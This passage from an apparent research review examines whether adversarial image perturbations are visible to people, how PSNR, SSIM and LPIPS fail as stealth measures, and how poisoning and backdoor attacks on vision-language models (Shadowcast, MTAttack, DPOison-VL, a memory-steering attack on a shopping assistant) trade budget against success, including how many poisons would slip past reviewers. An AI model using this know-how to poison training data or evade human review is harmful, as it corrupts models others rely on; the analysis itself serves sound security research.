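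The effect began at much smaller budgets. At an L2 budget of about 9, people chose the targeted category more than 10% of the time, compared with roughly 1.5% for an average wrong category on unaltered pictures. A budget of 9 allows a root-mean-square change of 5.9 levels, less than the 8 levels that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits. An L2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate much larger changes in a few places, so the result doesn't show that 8/255 is enough to change labels. But it weakens any general claim that perturbations of that size leave people's labels unchanged, especially perturbations made with adversarially trained networks.

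There is little direct evidence at 8/255. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) altered photographs from CIFAR-100, which are 32 pixels wide, to attack a model hardened against perturbations. The model classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. When Fort showed both altered pictures to a lecture audience with a limited set of answers, people consistently chose the same wrong labels as the model. Fort concludes that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see. However, the demonstration used only two pictures, and Fort reports neither a count of the answers nor the audience's labels for the originals. The experiments by Dujmović and colleagues show how much a limited set of answers can affect agreement between people and models.

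### Why small images and large budgets make this possible

An MNIST digit is a few strokes on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. The same proportion of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 64 times as many pixels. Small photographs also give people less evidence. A house 20 pixels wide is little more than a few patches of light and dark, and a modest change to those patches may suggest something else. Enlarging small pictures for viewing also makes the changes easier to see.

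The budget determines how much of the original an attacker can remove. MNIST strokes are nearly white (1) on black (0). With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can darken a stroke to 0.6 and lighten the background to 0.4, which cuts the difference from 1 to 0.2. A budget of 0.5 can make the digit disappear. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can only cut the difference to about 0.94, so the stroke remains clearly visible.

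Photographs can contain much weaker boundaries, such as a distant ridge only ten levels darker than the sky. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker darken the sky by 8 levels and brighten the ridge by 8, which is enough to erase that ridge or draw a similar one elsewhere. This may help explain how a sea came to look like a mountain. A sharply lit dog that fills a large photograph is much harder to disguise.

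### Whether a slight bias would alter annotation

The forced-choice results allow a rough estimate for labelling. When a person compares two pictures, d′ is √2 × z(share choosing the expected picture). A share of 52% gives a d′ of about 0.07, and 59%, the top of the estimated range for the larger budgets, gives about 0.32.

Suppose annotators mislabel 1% of dogs as cats. If a perturbation moved their impression towards "cat" by 0.07 standard deviations, the error rate would rise to about 1.2%. A shift of 0.32 would raise it to about 2.2%. For a picture that splits annotators evenly, the same shifts would raise the share answering "cat" to about 53% and 63%.

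These figures probably overstate the effect. The two pictures in each pair differed only in their perturbations, so a small difference was easier to notice, and in the experiment with two targets the two were perturbed towards different classes. An annotator usually sees one version, and the rest of the picture gives much stronger evidence of what it shows. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when labelling single adversarial images, even with perturbations of 16 levels. A bias just above chance should therefore make almost no difference when annotators label clear photographs.

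Faint perturbations more easily change what people see in an ambiguous picture. The supplement to Elsayed and colleagues shows a cat that resembles a dog, and the researchers judged that a perturbation of only 8 levels made it look more like a dog. They did not test this picture on participants.

A clean-label attacker gains nothing by changing the label people would give an image. If the perturbation made a dog look like a cat to human viewers, a reviewer would reject the caption "dog", and an annotator working without a caption would write "cat". These poison images can pass a label check because perturbations at ordinary budgets have only a weak effect on what people think an image shows.

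Developers collect preference data by asking people to choose the better of two pictures, which is closer to the forced-choice experiments. If the pictures were nearly equal in quality, a perturbation might change some of their choices. At a rate of 52%, the favored picture would get 5,200 votes in 10,000 comparisons. But the pictures usually differ in obvious ways, and people judge their quality rather than their resemblance to a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on individuals could be reliable across a population, though they did not test any practical use of it.

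## How well SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS agree with human ratings

Asking people what they can see takes time and money, so many papers support a claim of stealth with a similarity score computed from the original and altered images. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui et al., 2022) describes this as the common way to check that a change is imperceptible and lists PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS among the usual scores.

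A score can replace human viewers only if it correlates with what they notice. The two main studies of this seem to contradict each other. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and the changes people noticed. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 scores, and even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

### PSNR restates the budget

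PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the altered image. With z for the perturbation and d for the number of values in the image:

RMSE = ‖z‖₂ / √d

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

The unit is the decibel (dB). A smaller perturbation has a higher PSNR, and halving every change adds about 6 dB.

An L-infinity budget sets a minimum PSNR. If no pixel value changes by more than ε levels, the RMSE cannot exceed ε, so the PSNR cannot fall below 20 × log₁₀(255/ε).

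| L-infinity budget | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 48.1 dB |
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB |

Every perturbation within a budget of 8/255 has a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, so a paper that reports a PSNR above 30 dB at that budget has shown nothing about visibility. Suppose an attacker writes a word across a plain grey sky in large letters that are 8 levels lighter than the background and cover a tenth of the picture. The PSNR is 40.1 dB, but people should be able to read the word.

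In the results that Tran and colleagues offer as evidence of imperceptibility, PSNR adds little to the norm budgets. Their L-infinity budget for small photographs was 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, which guarantees at least 30.5 dB, and the two L-infinity attacks they tested scored 31.2 and 30.8 dB. Both L2 attacks scored 40.89 dB, exactly what the L2 budget of 0.5 implies for an image with 3,072 values. They left out RMSE because their own attack mixes several norms, but they kept PSNR, which is RMSE on another scale. They concede in an appendix that PSNR is basically the L2 norm.

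Newer papers still report such figures. For example, the 2026 paper on the poisoning attack DPOison-VL reports a root-mean-square error of 0.019, which corresponds to a PSNR of 34.4 dB.

### SSIM compares small windows

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images one small window at a time, typically 11 by 11 pixels. In each window, μₓ and μᵧ are the average values of the two images, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is their covariance, which measures how far they vary together:

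SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The constants prevent division by zero, and on the 0 to 255 scale they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Comparing four changes with the same RMSE shows which kinds of change get higher SSIM scores. The scores below are calculated from the SSIM formula with the usual window, which gives more weight to pixels near its centre.

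| Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey (128), every value raised by 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |
| Plain grey, stripes 16 pixels wide, alternately 8 levels lighter and darker | 30.1 dB | about 0.87 |
| Plain grey, random speckle of plus or minus 8 levels | 30.1 dB | about 0.49 |
| Strong texture (standard deviation 40), the same speckle | 30.1 dB | about 0.98 |

SSIM has a clear advantage over PSNR here because it accounts for masking. The speckle halves the SSIM score on plain grey and barely lowers it in strong texture. But the stripes get a much higher SSIM score than the speckle, although contrast thresholds suggest that people would see the stripes far more easily at normal size. Most of the windows lie almost entirely inside one stripe, so the formula treats the stripe as a change in brightness, which barely lowers the score. Averaging the scores across windows can also hide a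 local fault. If a tenth of a picture scored 0.49 and the rest were untouched, the whole picture would score 0.95.

Sen and colleagues had already found that just-noticeable changes of different kinds get very different SSIM scores.

### LPIPS compares network activations

LPIPS, the learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a neural network that someone has already trained to classify pictures. It then compares the network's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes at each position in the image. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, write the distance as:

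LPIPS(x, y) = Σⱼ 1/(HⱼWⱼ) × Σ ‖wⱼ ⊙ (aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(y))‖₂²

Here aⱼ(x) is the vector of activations in layer j at one position, scaled to unit length. LPIPS subtracts one image's vector from the other's, multiplies each entry by its weight in wⱼ, and sums the squares. It averages the result over the layer's Hⱼ × Wⱼ positions and then sums over the layers, so identical images have a distance of 0. The weights come from human judgements about which of two distorted image patches looks closer to an original.

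Laidlaw and colleagues drop the learned weights from the formula above and take the square root of the total. The square root alone turns a distance of 0.25 into 0.5. They also report that distances from AlexNet, an early image classifier, tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50, a later one. An LPIPS value therefore means little unless the paper states the network and the version of the formula.

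LPIPS can detect changes that PSNR and SSIM miss. Tran and colleagues tested an attack that makes a few strong changes, leaving oddly coloured pixels that they call obvious to the naked eye. Its images scored slightly better than those from the matching L-infinity attack on PSNR (31.0 against 30.8 dB) and SSIM (0.958 against 0.954), but worse on LPIPS (a distance of 0.0117 against 0.0079).

### A correlation of 0.94 across attack settings

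Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on image pairs that they had shown in turn to workers on Mechanical Turk. The pairs came from seven attacks at three budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. Across these settings, the correlation between the average LPIPS distance and the share of pairs that workers called different was 0.94 with AlexNet and a little lower with ResNet-50. The researchers report the correlations for SSIM and the L2 norm only in a bar chart, but they say in the text that LPIPS did better than L2 even when its network had random, untrained weights.

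A correlation of 0.94 is high, but it is based on 21 points. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.86 to 0.98. They are not fully independent, because each attack contributes three points at rising budgets. A larger budget makes changes more noticeable and increases almost any distance measure, so even a crude measure would show some of this correlation. LPIPS was better than the pixel norms at the harder task of placing different kinds of attack on one scale. The pixel norms gave attacks vastly different distances even when people found them about equally visible.

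### Six attacks without a budget

The SCOOTER study examines six unrestricted attacks, which may change an image by any amount as long as the result looks natural. Three change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to redraw part or all of the image. The originals were 2,966 photographs from ImageNet. The target was a ResNet-50 classifier hardened against changes of up to 4/255, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes.

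Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants online. Each person had to pass a colour-vision test and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The instructions described the kinds of editing to look for, such as filters, recolouring and unusually sharp edges. In the main task, participants saw one image at a time without its original. They rated 50 unaltered images and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images served as attention checks. The final data contain 34,600 ratings from 346 people.

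| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
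| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare ratings of altered and unaltered images. An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings differ by less than 0.2 points. Most studies instead look for a significant difference, and some papers wrongly treat a failure to find one as proof that the groups are alike. The researchers chose the 0.2-point margin after simulating millions of groups of 50 participants to see how much the average rating for unaltered images varied by chance.

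All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failure alone doesn't prove that people noticed anything, since a very small study would fail too. But even the smallest of the six gaps, 1.11 points, is more than five times the margin, and testing the null hypothesis of a gap above 0.2 gave a p-value of about 1 for every attack, so the data strongly suggest that people did notice a difference. A seventh attack, designed to work on classifiers that its makers could not inspect, fooled the target only 3.6% of the time and still had a gap of 1.01 points.

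Subtle alterations apparently made people suspicious of all the images, even unaltered ones. People who saw the most convincing attack, AdvPP, gave unaltered photographs only 0.59 on average, compared with about 0.9 to 1.0 in most of the other groups. They also took longer, about 24 minutes instead of 18 or 19.

### How the scores did on the six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues then checked, separately for each attack, whether the images a score placed closest to their originals were also the ones people rated most real. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. TOPIQ, a newer learned quality score, did best overall. The ratings per image in the table were calculated from the study's published totals.

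| Attack | Ratings per altered image | Best of 15 scores | TOPIQ | Worst of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | 0.46 (TOPIQ) | 0.46 | 0.07 (SSIM) |
| cAdv | 3.4 | 0.17 (PieAPP) | −0.06 | −0.09 (VIF) |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | 0.15 (PSNR) | 0.13 | 0.03 (WaDIQaM) |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.27 (TOPIQ) | 0.27 | 0.01 (CW-SSIM) |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.10 (TOPIQ) | 0.10 | −0.16 (CW-SSIM) |
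| ACA | 2.3 | 0.14 (TOPIQ) | 0.14 | 0.04 (CW-SSIM) |

The correlations in the "best" column exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. LPIPS was one of the 15 scores, so its correlations were no higher than these. SSIM ranked last on SemanticAdv, perhaps because many programs compute it from brightness alone, while this attack changes hue and saturation.

The study also tried measures that compare whole collections of images. A ranking that combined seven of these with the average TOPIQ score put Natural Color Fool first, although people found it the most obvious of the six attacks. AdvPP, which people found the most convincing, came second to last. Sample size may explain part of this, because one of the measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the statistics of network features in two collections and tends to be inflated by small samples. Natural Color Fool produced more than 2,700 successful images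 and AdvPP only about 240, which put AdvPP at a disadvantage regardless of how its images looked.

### Why one correlation is high and the other low

The correlation of 0.94 uses averages over whole settings, while the SCOOTER correlations use single images within one attack. The same data can produce both results. In an invented example, an attack runs at three strengths on four photographs, and researchers record the distance a metric assigns to each altered image and the share of people who notice the change.

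| Photograph | Weak: distance, noticed | Medium: distance, noticed | Strong: distance, noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 10% | 0.2, 10% | 0.3, 45% |
| 2 | 0.2, 5% | 0.3, 50% | 0.4, 25% |
| 3 | 0.3, 20% | 0.4, 20% | 0.5, 55% |
| 4 | 0.4, 5% | 0.5, 20% | 0.6, 35% |
| Average | 0.25, 10% | 0.35, 25% | 0.45, 40% |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Within each column the correlation is exactly 0, and across all 12 images it is about 0.43. Averaging removes differences between photographs, such as texture, and leaves only the effect of strength. The score is a poor guide to whether people will notice a change in a particular image. At a distance of 0.4, the share who notice is 5%, 20% or 25%, depending on the setting.

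Averaging does not explain everything, however. Ranking the six SCOOTER attacks by their average TOPIQ score and by the average rating of their altered images gives a correlation of only about 0.37, which could easily be chance with six points. The attacks do not form a series of increasing perturbation budgets, which would raise both averages together. They also use different methods, such as tinting the whole picture or generating a new one.

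The two groups of viewers also had different tasks. Laidlaw's participants compared each altered image with its original, as LPIPS does. The SCOOTER participants judged each image on its own, so a large change that looked natural could earn a good rating from them but a bad metric score. ACA shows this mismatch most clearly. According to Fazlija and colleagues, it produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Distance from the original is then a poor guide to whether the new image looks like a real photograph.

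Noise in the ratings also lowers the SCOOTER correlations. With only one or two ratings per image, an image's average depends heavily on who rated it. Natural Color Fool had 1.7 ratings per image. If real differences between images made up a fifth of the variance in single ratings, even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about 0.55 with that many ratings, compared with about 0.85 with ten. Noise could therefore explain much of the poor result on Natural Color Fool, but not the result on AdvPP, where each image had about ten ratings and the best score still reached only 0.10. The AdvPP result is the study's strongest evidence against relying on such scores, because AdvPP was the hardest of the six attacks to see.

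### GPT-4o as a judge

A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether a language model could rate the images instead of people. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, nearly the same instructions and had it rate single images on the same scale. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the unaltered photographs. It gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from four of the attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, while the human average was −0.52.

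The 29% is still far above GPT-4o's false-alarm rate of at most 4.2%, so the model detected some trace of the attack. But it was least reliable on the two attacks that people also found hardest to spot. Developers can use a model like this to reject an attack with little effort, since people can probably see the changes in images that it flags consistently. People may still notice changes that the model doesn't flag.

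### Small changes that fool the scores

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested similarity scores on images designed to produce wrong results, which none of the tests above did. They took sets of three small image patches, an original and two distorted versions, and kept the 12,227 sets in which all five human judges had agreed on which version was closer to the original. They then slightly altered the closer version to try to make the other one score as more similar.

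One attack used projected gradient descent (PGD) and changed no pixel value by more than about 3.8 levels. Another changed a single pixel. The last two columns count only the judgements that the score got right before the attack.

| Score | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% |
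| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than SSIM and L2 did on ordinary distortions, but it was much easier to fool with PGD. It is vulnerable because it relies on a neural network, and small perturbations can disturb a network's activations. DISTS, another learned score, resisted PGD about as well as L2, so learned scores don't have to be this fragile.

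Ghildyal and Liu checked invisibility only by looking at the images themselves. This seems reasonable for PGD, since the average change needed to reverse LPIPS with AlexNet was about 1.3 levels. It is more doubtful for the one-pixel attack. In one of their examples, the RMSE implies that the pixel changed by roughly 88 levels if all three colours changed equally, and a viewer who enlarged the patch might well notice that.

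A change that fools one score may not fool another. The researchers made 2,726 images that fooled LPIPS with AlexNet by moving pixels slightly. These images reversed only 4% of the correct judgements made by SSIM and 6% of those made by LPIPS with VGG. After the researchers added 20 steps of PGD, the figures rose to 26% and 43%. A second score that the attacker did not target is therefore a useful check, but an attacker can weaken it.

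These attacks mostly raise the measured distance between the original and an image that looks close to it. An attacker who wants to hide a visible change instead needs a low distance for an image that people can tell apart from the original. Ghildyal and Liu show that this is also possible, by altering the more distorted of two versions until it scores as closer to the original.

### The repair attempted in R-LPIPS

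Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to make LPIPS more robust to small perturbations. While learning its weights from human judgements, they repeatedly added whichever small perturbation would most reduce the score's accuracy. They call the result R-LPIPS, for "robust".

R-LPIPS only partly fixed the vulnerability of LPIPS to attack. When an attacker could change both versions of a patch by up to 8/255, agreement with people on patches distorted by neural networks fell from 83.5% to 68.9% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 73.7% for R-LPIPS. On traditional distortions such as blur and noise, R-LPIPS did almost no better than LPIPS under this attack (63.9% against 63.5%), and its agreement on unattacked images was 3.6 percentage points lower.

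Ghazanfari and colleagues also altered ImageNet photographs by up to 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, choosing changes that disturbed the activations as much as possible. Nearly all of the altered photographs had an LPIPS distance above 0.5, which the researchers take as the point where people see a difference. The photographs' R-LPIPS distances were small, which the researchers count as a success because they consider such changes nearly imperceptible. But they did not test that on people, and 0.05 is almost 13 levels, more than the 8 at which people spotted most of the altered bird photographs. The changes to the ImageNet photographs may therefore have been visible, in which case LPIPS was correct and R-LPIPS was wrong.

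A similar problem affects the claim that R-LPIPS leads to stronger attacks. Limiting an attack to an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5 instead of an LPIPS distance of 0.5 lowered the accuracy of one hardened classifier from 9.8% to 0.2%. But R-LPIPS tends to give smaller distances, so the same limit probably allows larger changes. Without a test on people, we can't tell whether the stronger attack is equally hard to see.

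### Optimising against the score

Researchers validate a score by measuring how well it tracks human judgement on a particular set of images. An attacker who uses the score as a limit can search beyond that set, among all the images within the limit, for one that fools the model. Larger changes usually fool models more easily, so the search tends to find images whose changes are larger than the score suggests, and these are often more visible too.

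Suppose a score estimates visibility with random, normally distributed errors that are small for a typical image and cancel out over many images. If an attacker tries 1,000 candidates and keeps the one whose visibility the score underestimates most, the score's error for that image will be about 3.2 standard deviations. An attack that follows the model's gradients searches far more efficiently than trying candidates one by one.

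Laidlaw and colleagues' results fit this account. Two of their seven attacks, PPGD and LPA, used an LPIPS distance as their perturbation budget. LPA was the more powerful of the two, and people noticed its perturbations more often than PPGD's at every budget.

| LPIPS budget | PPGD: called "different" | LPA: called "different" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |

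If LPIPS measured visibility equally well for both attacks, the two columns should be close. The budgets are limits, not measured distances, so part of the difference may arise because PPGD used less of its budget. But the table comes from the same study as the correlation of 0.94, so two attacks at one budget can differ threefold even when the correlation across settings is high.

The same objection applies when an attack reduces SSIM loss or LPIPS while building the perturbation and a good value of that same score is then used as evidence of stealth, because the attack was designed to produce that value. A score that the attack did not optimize is better evidence, and a test on people is better still.

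### What a reported score can support

Similarity scores are most useful for ranking perturbations of the same kind. If one attack runs on the same photographs at two budgets, the version with higher PSNR and SSIM and lower LPIPS is almost certainly harder to see. Comparisons between different kinds of perturbation are unreliable, even at the same budget. At 16/255, for example, people picked out AnyAttack's images far more often than SSA-CWA's, even though AnyAttack's average change corresponds to a higher PSNR (24.9 dB, compared with 24.4 dB for SSA-CWA).

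No single score reliably marks the point where changes become visible. People spotted most of the bird photographs altered at 8/255, whose PSNR must have been at least 30.1 dB, but only about a quarter of the M-Attack-V2 images at the same budget, whose PSNR was about 32 dB. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people missed most of the changes from both attacks that used an LPIPS budget of 0.5, the value Ghazanfari and colleagues treat as a threshold.

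PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS don't account for viewing distance or screen size, so their values stay the same when a reviewer zooms in. Researchers can set a detection threshold for their own attack by showing people images perturbed at several strengths and noting the score at which detection rises above the false-alarm rate. They would need to repeat the test for a new attack or if reviewers use a different zoom level.

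## Poisoning experiments that vary the perturbation budget

An attacker who wants a poison image to go unnoticed should change it as little as possible, but a small perturbation budget also limits the image's effect on a model that trains on it. Few papers have measured how much lowering the budget weakens the attack. Most use one value, often 8/255, and vary something else.

### Why a larger budget helps and why the gain levels off

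A budget of 8/255 allows every perturbation that 4/255 allows, and many more. The best poison at the larger budget therefore can't be weaker than the best one at the smaller budget, and it is usually stronger, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. For a small perturbation z, each feature that a vision encoder computes changes by about:

g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + g_d z_d

Here gᵢ is the feature's sensitivity to the i-th pixel value. If no pixel value can change by more than ε, the total shift can't exceed ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|), so doubling the budget ε doubles the largest possible shift.

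The success rate isn't proportional to the shift, though. Suppose a poisoner wants a picture of a dog to have the features of a particular fish, and the two pictures' features lie 10 units apart. If each level of budget moves the dog's features by one unit, 4 levels cover 40% of the distance, 8 levels cover 80%, and 10 levels cover all of it, so raising the budget to 16 brings no further gain. The distance varies between pictures, so the success rate climbs steeply as the budget reaches the distance many of them need, then flattens once only the hardest remain. The formula also becomes unreliable for large perturbations, because the sensitivities change as the picture does.

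The necessary budget also depends on how the victim model is trained. Shafahi and colleagues needed only 2 levels when training adjusted just the last layer of the network. When a model trains from scratch, its features keep changing, so an attacker can't rely on one fixed encoder. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) reported the first poisoning method to cause chosen misclassifications in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset. The method alters only a small fraction of the training images, and the paper calls the result "nearly imperceptible to humans", a slightly more cautious claim than those in many later papers.

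### Shadowcast's single budget

Xu and colleagues present Shadowcast as the first stealthy poisoning attack on vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. They fine-tuned one such model, LLaVA-1.5, on 3,500 pictures with detailed descriptions, plus between 5 and 200 poisons. The vision encoder stayed fixed during fine-tuning, which favours the attacker. All the poisons had a perturbation budget of 8/255, so the experiment tested the effect of the number of poisons but not the effect of the budget.

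With 30 poison samples, less than 1% of the training data, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With more than 50, the model identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in over 95% of unaltered test photographs and a check-engine light as a low-fuel light in over 80%, also in unaltered photographs.

The paper's human evaluation doesn't test whether people notice the perturbations. Eleven participants completed 18 surveys, each with 30 of the model's answers. They judged whether each answer expressed the attacker's message, how coherent it was and how well it fitted the picture. The pictures were unaltered test photographs, such as pictures of hamburgers, so the participants never judged a poison image. The evidence for stealth is a set of example image pairs in the appendix that Xu and colleagues call "almost indistinguishable".

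### Two sweeps of the budget

In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) tested three perturbation budgets and gave a stealth score for each. The attack targets a shopping assistant that stores users' photographs and consults them when making later recommendations. An altered photograph in this memory steers the assistant towards the attacker's product. The model never trains on the photograph, so it is not a poison image in the usual sense, but the attacker has the same reason to hide the alteration, because someone might check the stored photographs.

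| Budget | Attack success rate | Successes per failure | Stealth score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 61.2% | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 8/255 | 82.3% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.7% | 8.7 | 3.4 |

Raising the budget from 4 to 8 levels increased the success rate by 21 percentage points, while raising it from 8 to 16 added only 7. Part of this slowdown was unavoidable, since the rate at 8 levels was already 82%, leaving only 18 points to gain. The third column accounts for this limit by using the ratio of successes to failures. The first doubling of the budget multiplied this ratio by 2.9 and the second by 1.9, so the gain still shrank, but less sharply than it did in percentage points.

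Stealth followed the opposite pattern, with the score falling by 0.3 when the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255 and by 0.8 when it doubled again to 16/255. On these figures, 8/255 looks like a sensible compromise, since a budget of 4/255 gives up a lot of strength for a slightly better stealth score, while 16/255 gives up a lot of stealth for slightly more strength.

The stealth scores are much less trustworthy than the success rates. Qian describes them as human ratings, but doesn't say how many people gave them, what the raters saw or what question they answered. The paper gives more detail about its other human judgements. For example, three annotators checked 500 attacks to see whether the recommendations seemed natural or suspiciously promoted. The paper also gives no stealth score for unaltered photographs. If they would have scored 4.3, then a score of 4.2 would mean that people could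 barely tell altered photographs from unaltered ones, but if they would have scored 5, many raters probably saw something. The reported spread is 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the fall from 4.5 to 4.2 could easily be noise.

The second sweep starts at the budget where the first one ends. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted four backdoors in one model at once. Each backdoor had its own trigger, a faint pattern covering the whole picture, and was meant to make the model describe a different person. The paper usually uses a budget of 24/255. For comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted an earlier attack, VL-Trojan, to the same task. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. The last column is 100% minus the two reported rates.

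| Attack | Budget | Right target | Wrong target | No target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAttack | 16/255 | 91.8% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| MTAttack | 20/255 | 91.3% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| MTAttack | 24/255 | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| VL-Trojan | 16/255 | 7.3% | 36.0% | 56.7% |
| VL-Trojan | 20/255 | 52.5% | 44.0% | 3.6% |
| VL-Trojan | 24/255 | 40.8% | 46.2% | 13.1% |

The figures only loosely support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a higher budget improves the success rate. MTAttack did no better at 20 levels than at 16, and VL-Trojan did worse at 24 than at 20. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the drop must come from how the attack searched for its patterns or from chance differences in training.

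The last column helps explain the results. At 16 levels, the model already reacted to MTAttack's triggers in more than 99% of cases, so a stronger pattern could help only by making the four triggers easier to tell apart. The model often missed VL-Trojan's triggers at 16 levels. At 20 it nearly always reacted to them, but it named the wrong person almost as often as the right one. The extra contrast made VL-Trojan's patterns easier to detect but didn't make them distinct enough from each other.

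All three budgets are large for perturbations that are claimed to be stealthy. At 24/255, a pixel value can move by 9.4% of the full range, three times as far as at 8/255, and the lowest possible PSNR is 20.5 dB. The paper shows example pictures at each budget but includes no human study of them.

A reviewer who compared the captions in this training data with the pictures could reject the poisoned examples at any perturbation budget, because the two don't match. The attacker adds the trigger to ordinary photographs and gives them captions about a chosen target, such as Elon Musk in a Tesla factory. A faint trigger matters more after training, when the attacker gives the model a picture that other people may also see.

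### Strength without a visible increase in the budget

The budget limits a perturbation's size but is a poor guide to its effect. *DPOison-VL* shows this most clearly because it tested several methods at 8/255 on the same model, Qwen3-VL-2B. The attack poisons preference data, in which each picture comes with a better and a worse answer. It changes only the pictures, so the answers and the choice between them stay correct. The three tasks were to make the model mistake Trump for Biden, a red car for a blue one and a red traffic light for a green one.

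| What the attacker did to the pictures | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Random perturbation | 2.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98% |

(Poisons made up 5% of the data for the car task and 2% for the others.)

Random changes had no effect, while the paper's own method succeeded in most cases at the same limit. Feature collision, the approach behind Shadowcast, barely worked here, although Shadowcast reached over 95% at 8/255 on the same Biden and Trump photographs. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of training, so the comparison isn't a clean test. It still shows that a success rate at 8/255 depends on the attack method and the victim model as much as on the budget.

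The paper supports its stealth claim with similarity scores:

| Task | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump as Biden | 34.4 dB | 0.870 | 0.147 |
| Red car as blue | 34.3 dB | 0.897 | 0.244 |
| Red light as green | 34.4 dB | 0.881 | 0.185 |

The PSNR is about 4 dB above the minimum that a budget of 8/255 guarantees, so the attack used about 60% of the change available to it. SSIM and LPIPS also take account of how the changes are arranged, but they give conflicting results for the car pictures, which have the best SSIM of the three groups and the worst LPIPS. One possible reason is that the car photographs contain more texture, which raises SSIM by masking the noise, while the perturbation has a larger effect on the network behind LPIPS. Without human ratings, we can't tell which score better reflects how the car pictures look to people, or whether any of the three groups would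 pass human review. The language model's check that each picture kept its meaning doesn't help, because obviously speckled pictures could pass it. The scores do show that the poison images remain close copies of the originals, without gross damage.

### Numbers, unknown encoders and image processing

An attacker who lowers the perturbation budget can try to compensate by adding more poisoned images, though each one is another image that a reviewer might notice. In both *DPOison-VL* and the Shadowcast experiments, attack success generally rose with the share of poisoned data.

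The hit rates from the visibility experiments give a rough estimate of how many poisons a reviewer would catch. People judged 27% of the M-Attack-V2 images at 8/255 to be altered, and 7% of the clean ones. At those rates, a reviewer of Shadowcast's 50 poisons and 3,500 clean pictures would flag about 14 of the poisons and 240 of the clean pictures. If the reviewer discarded everything flagged, about 36 poisons would remain, more than the 30 that gave a success rate above 60%. Fewer than ten would remain if the reviewer caught over 80%, as people did with the bird photographs. Both sets of participants knew to look for perturbations, so an ordinary reviewer would probably catch fewer. A poisoner therefore doesn't need every image to escape notice, and the average hit rate matters more than whether people notice the most visible poison.

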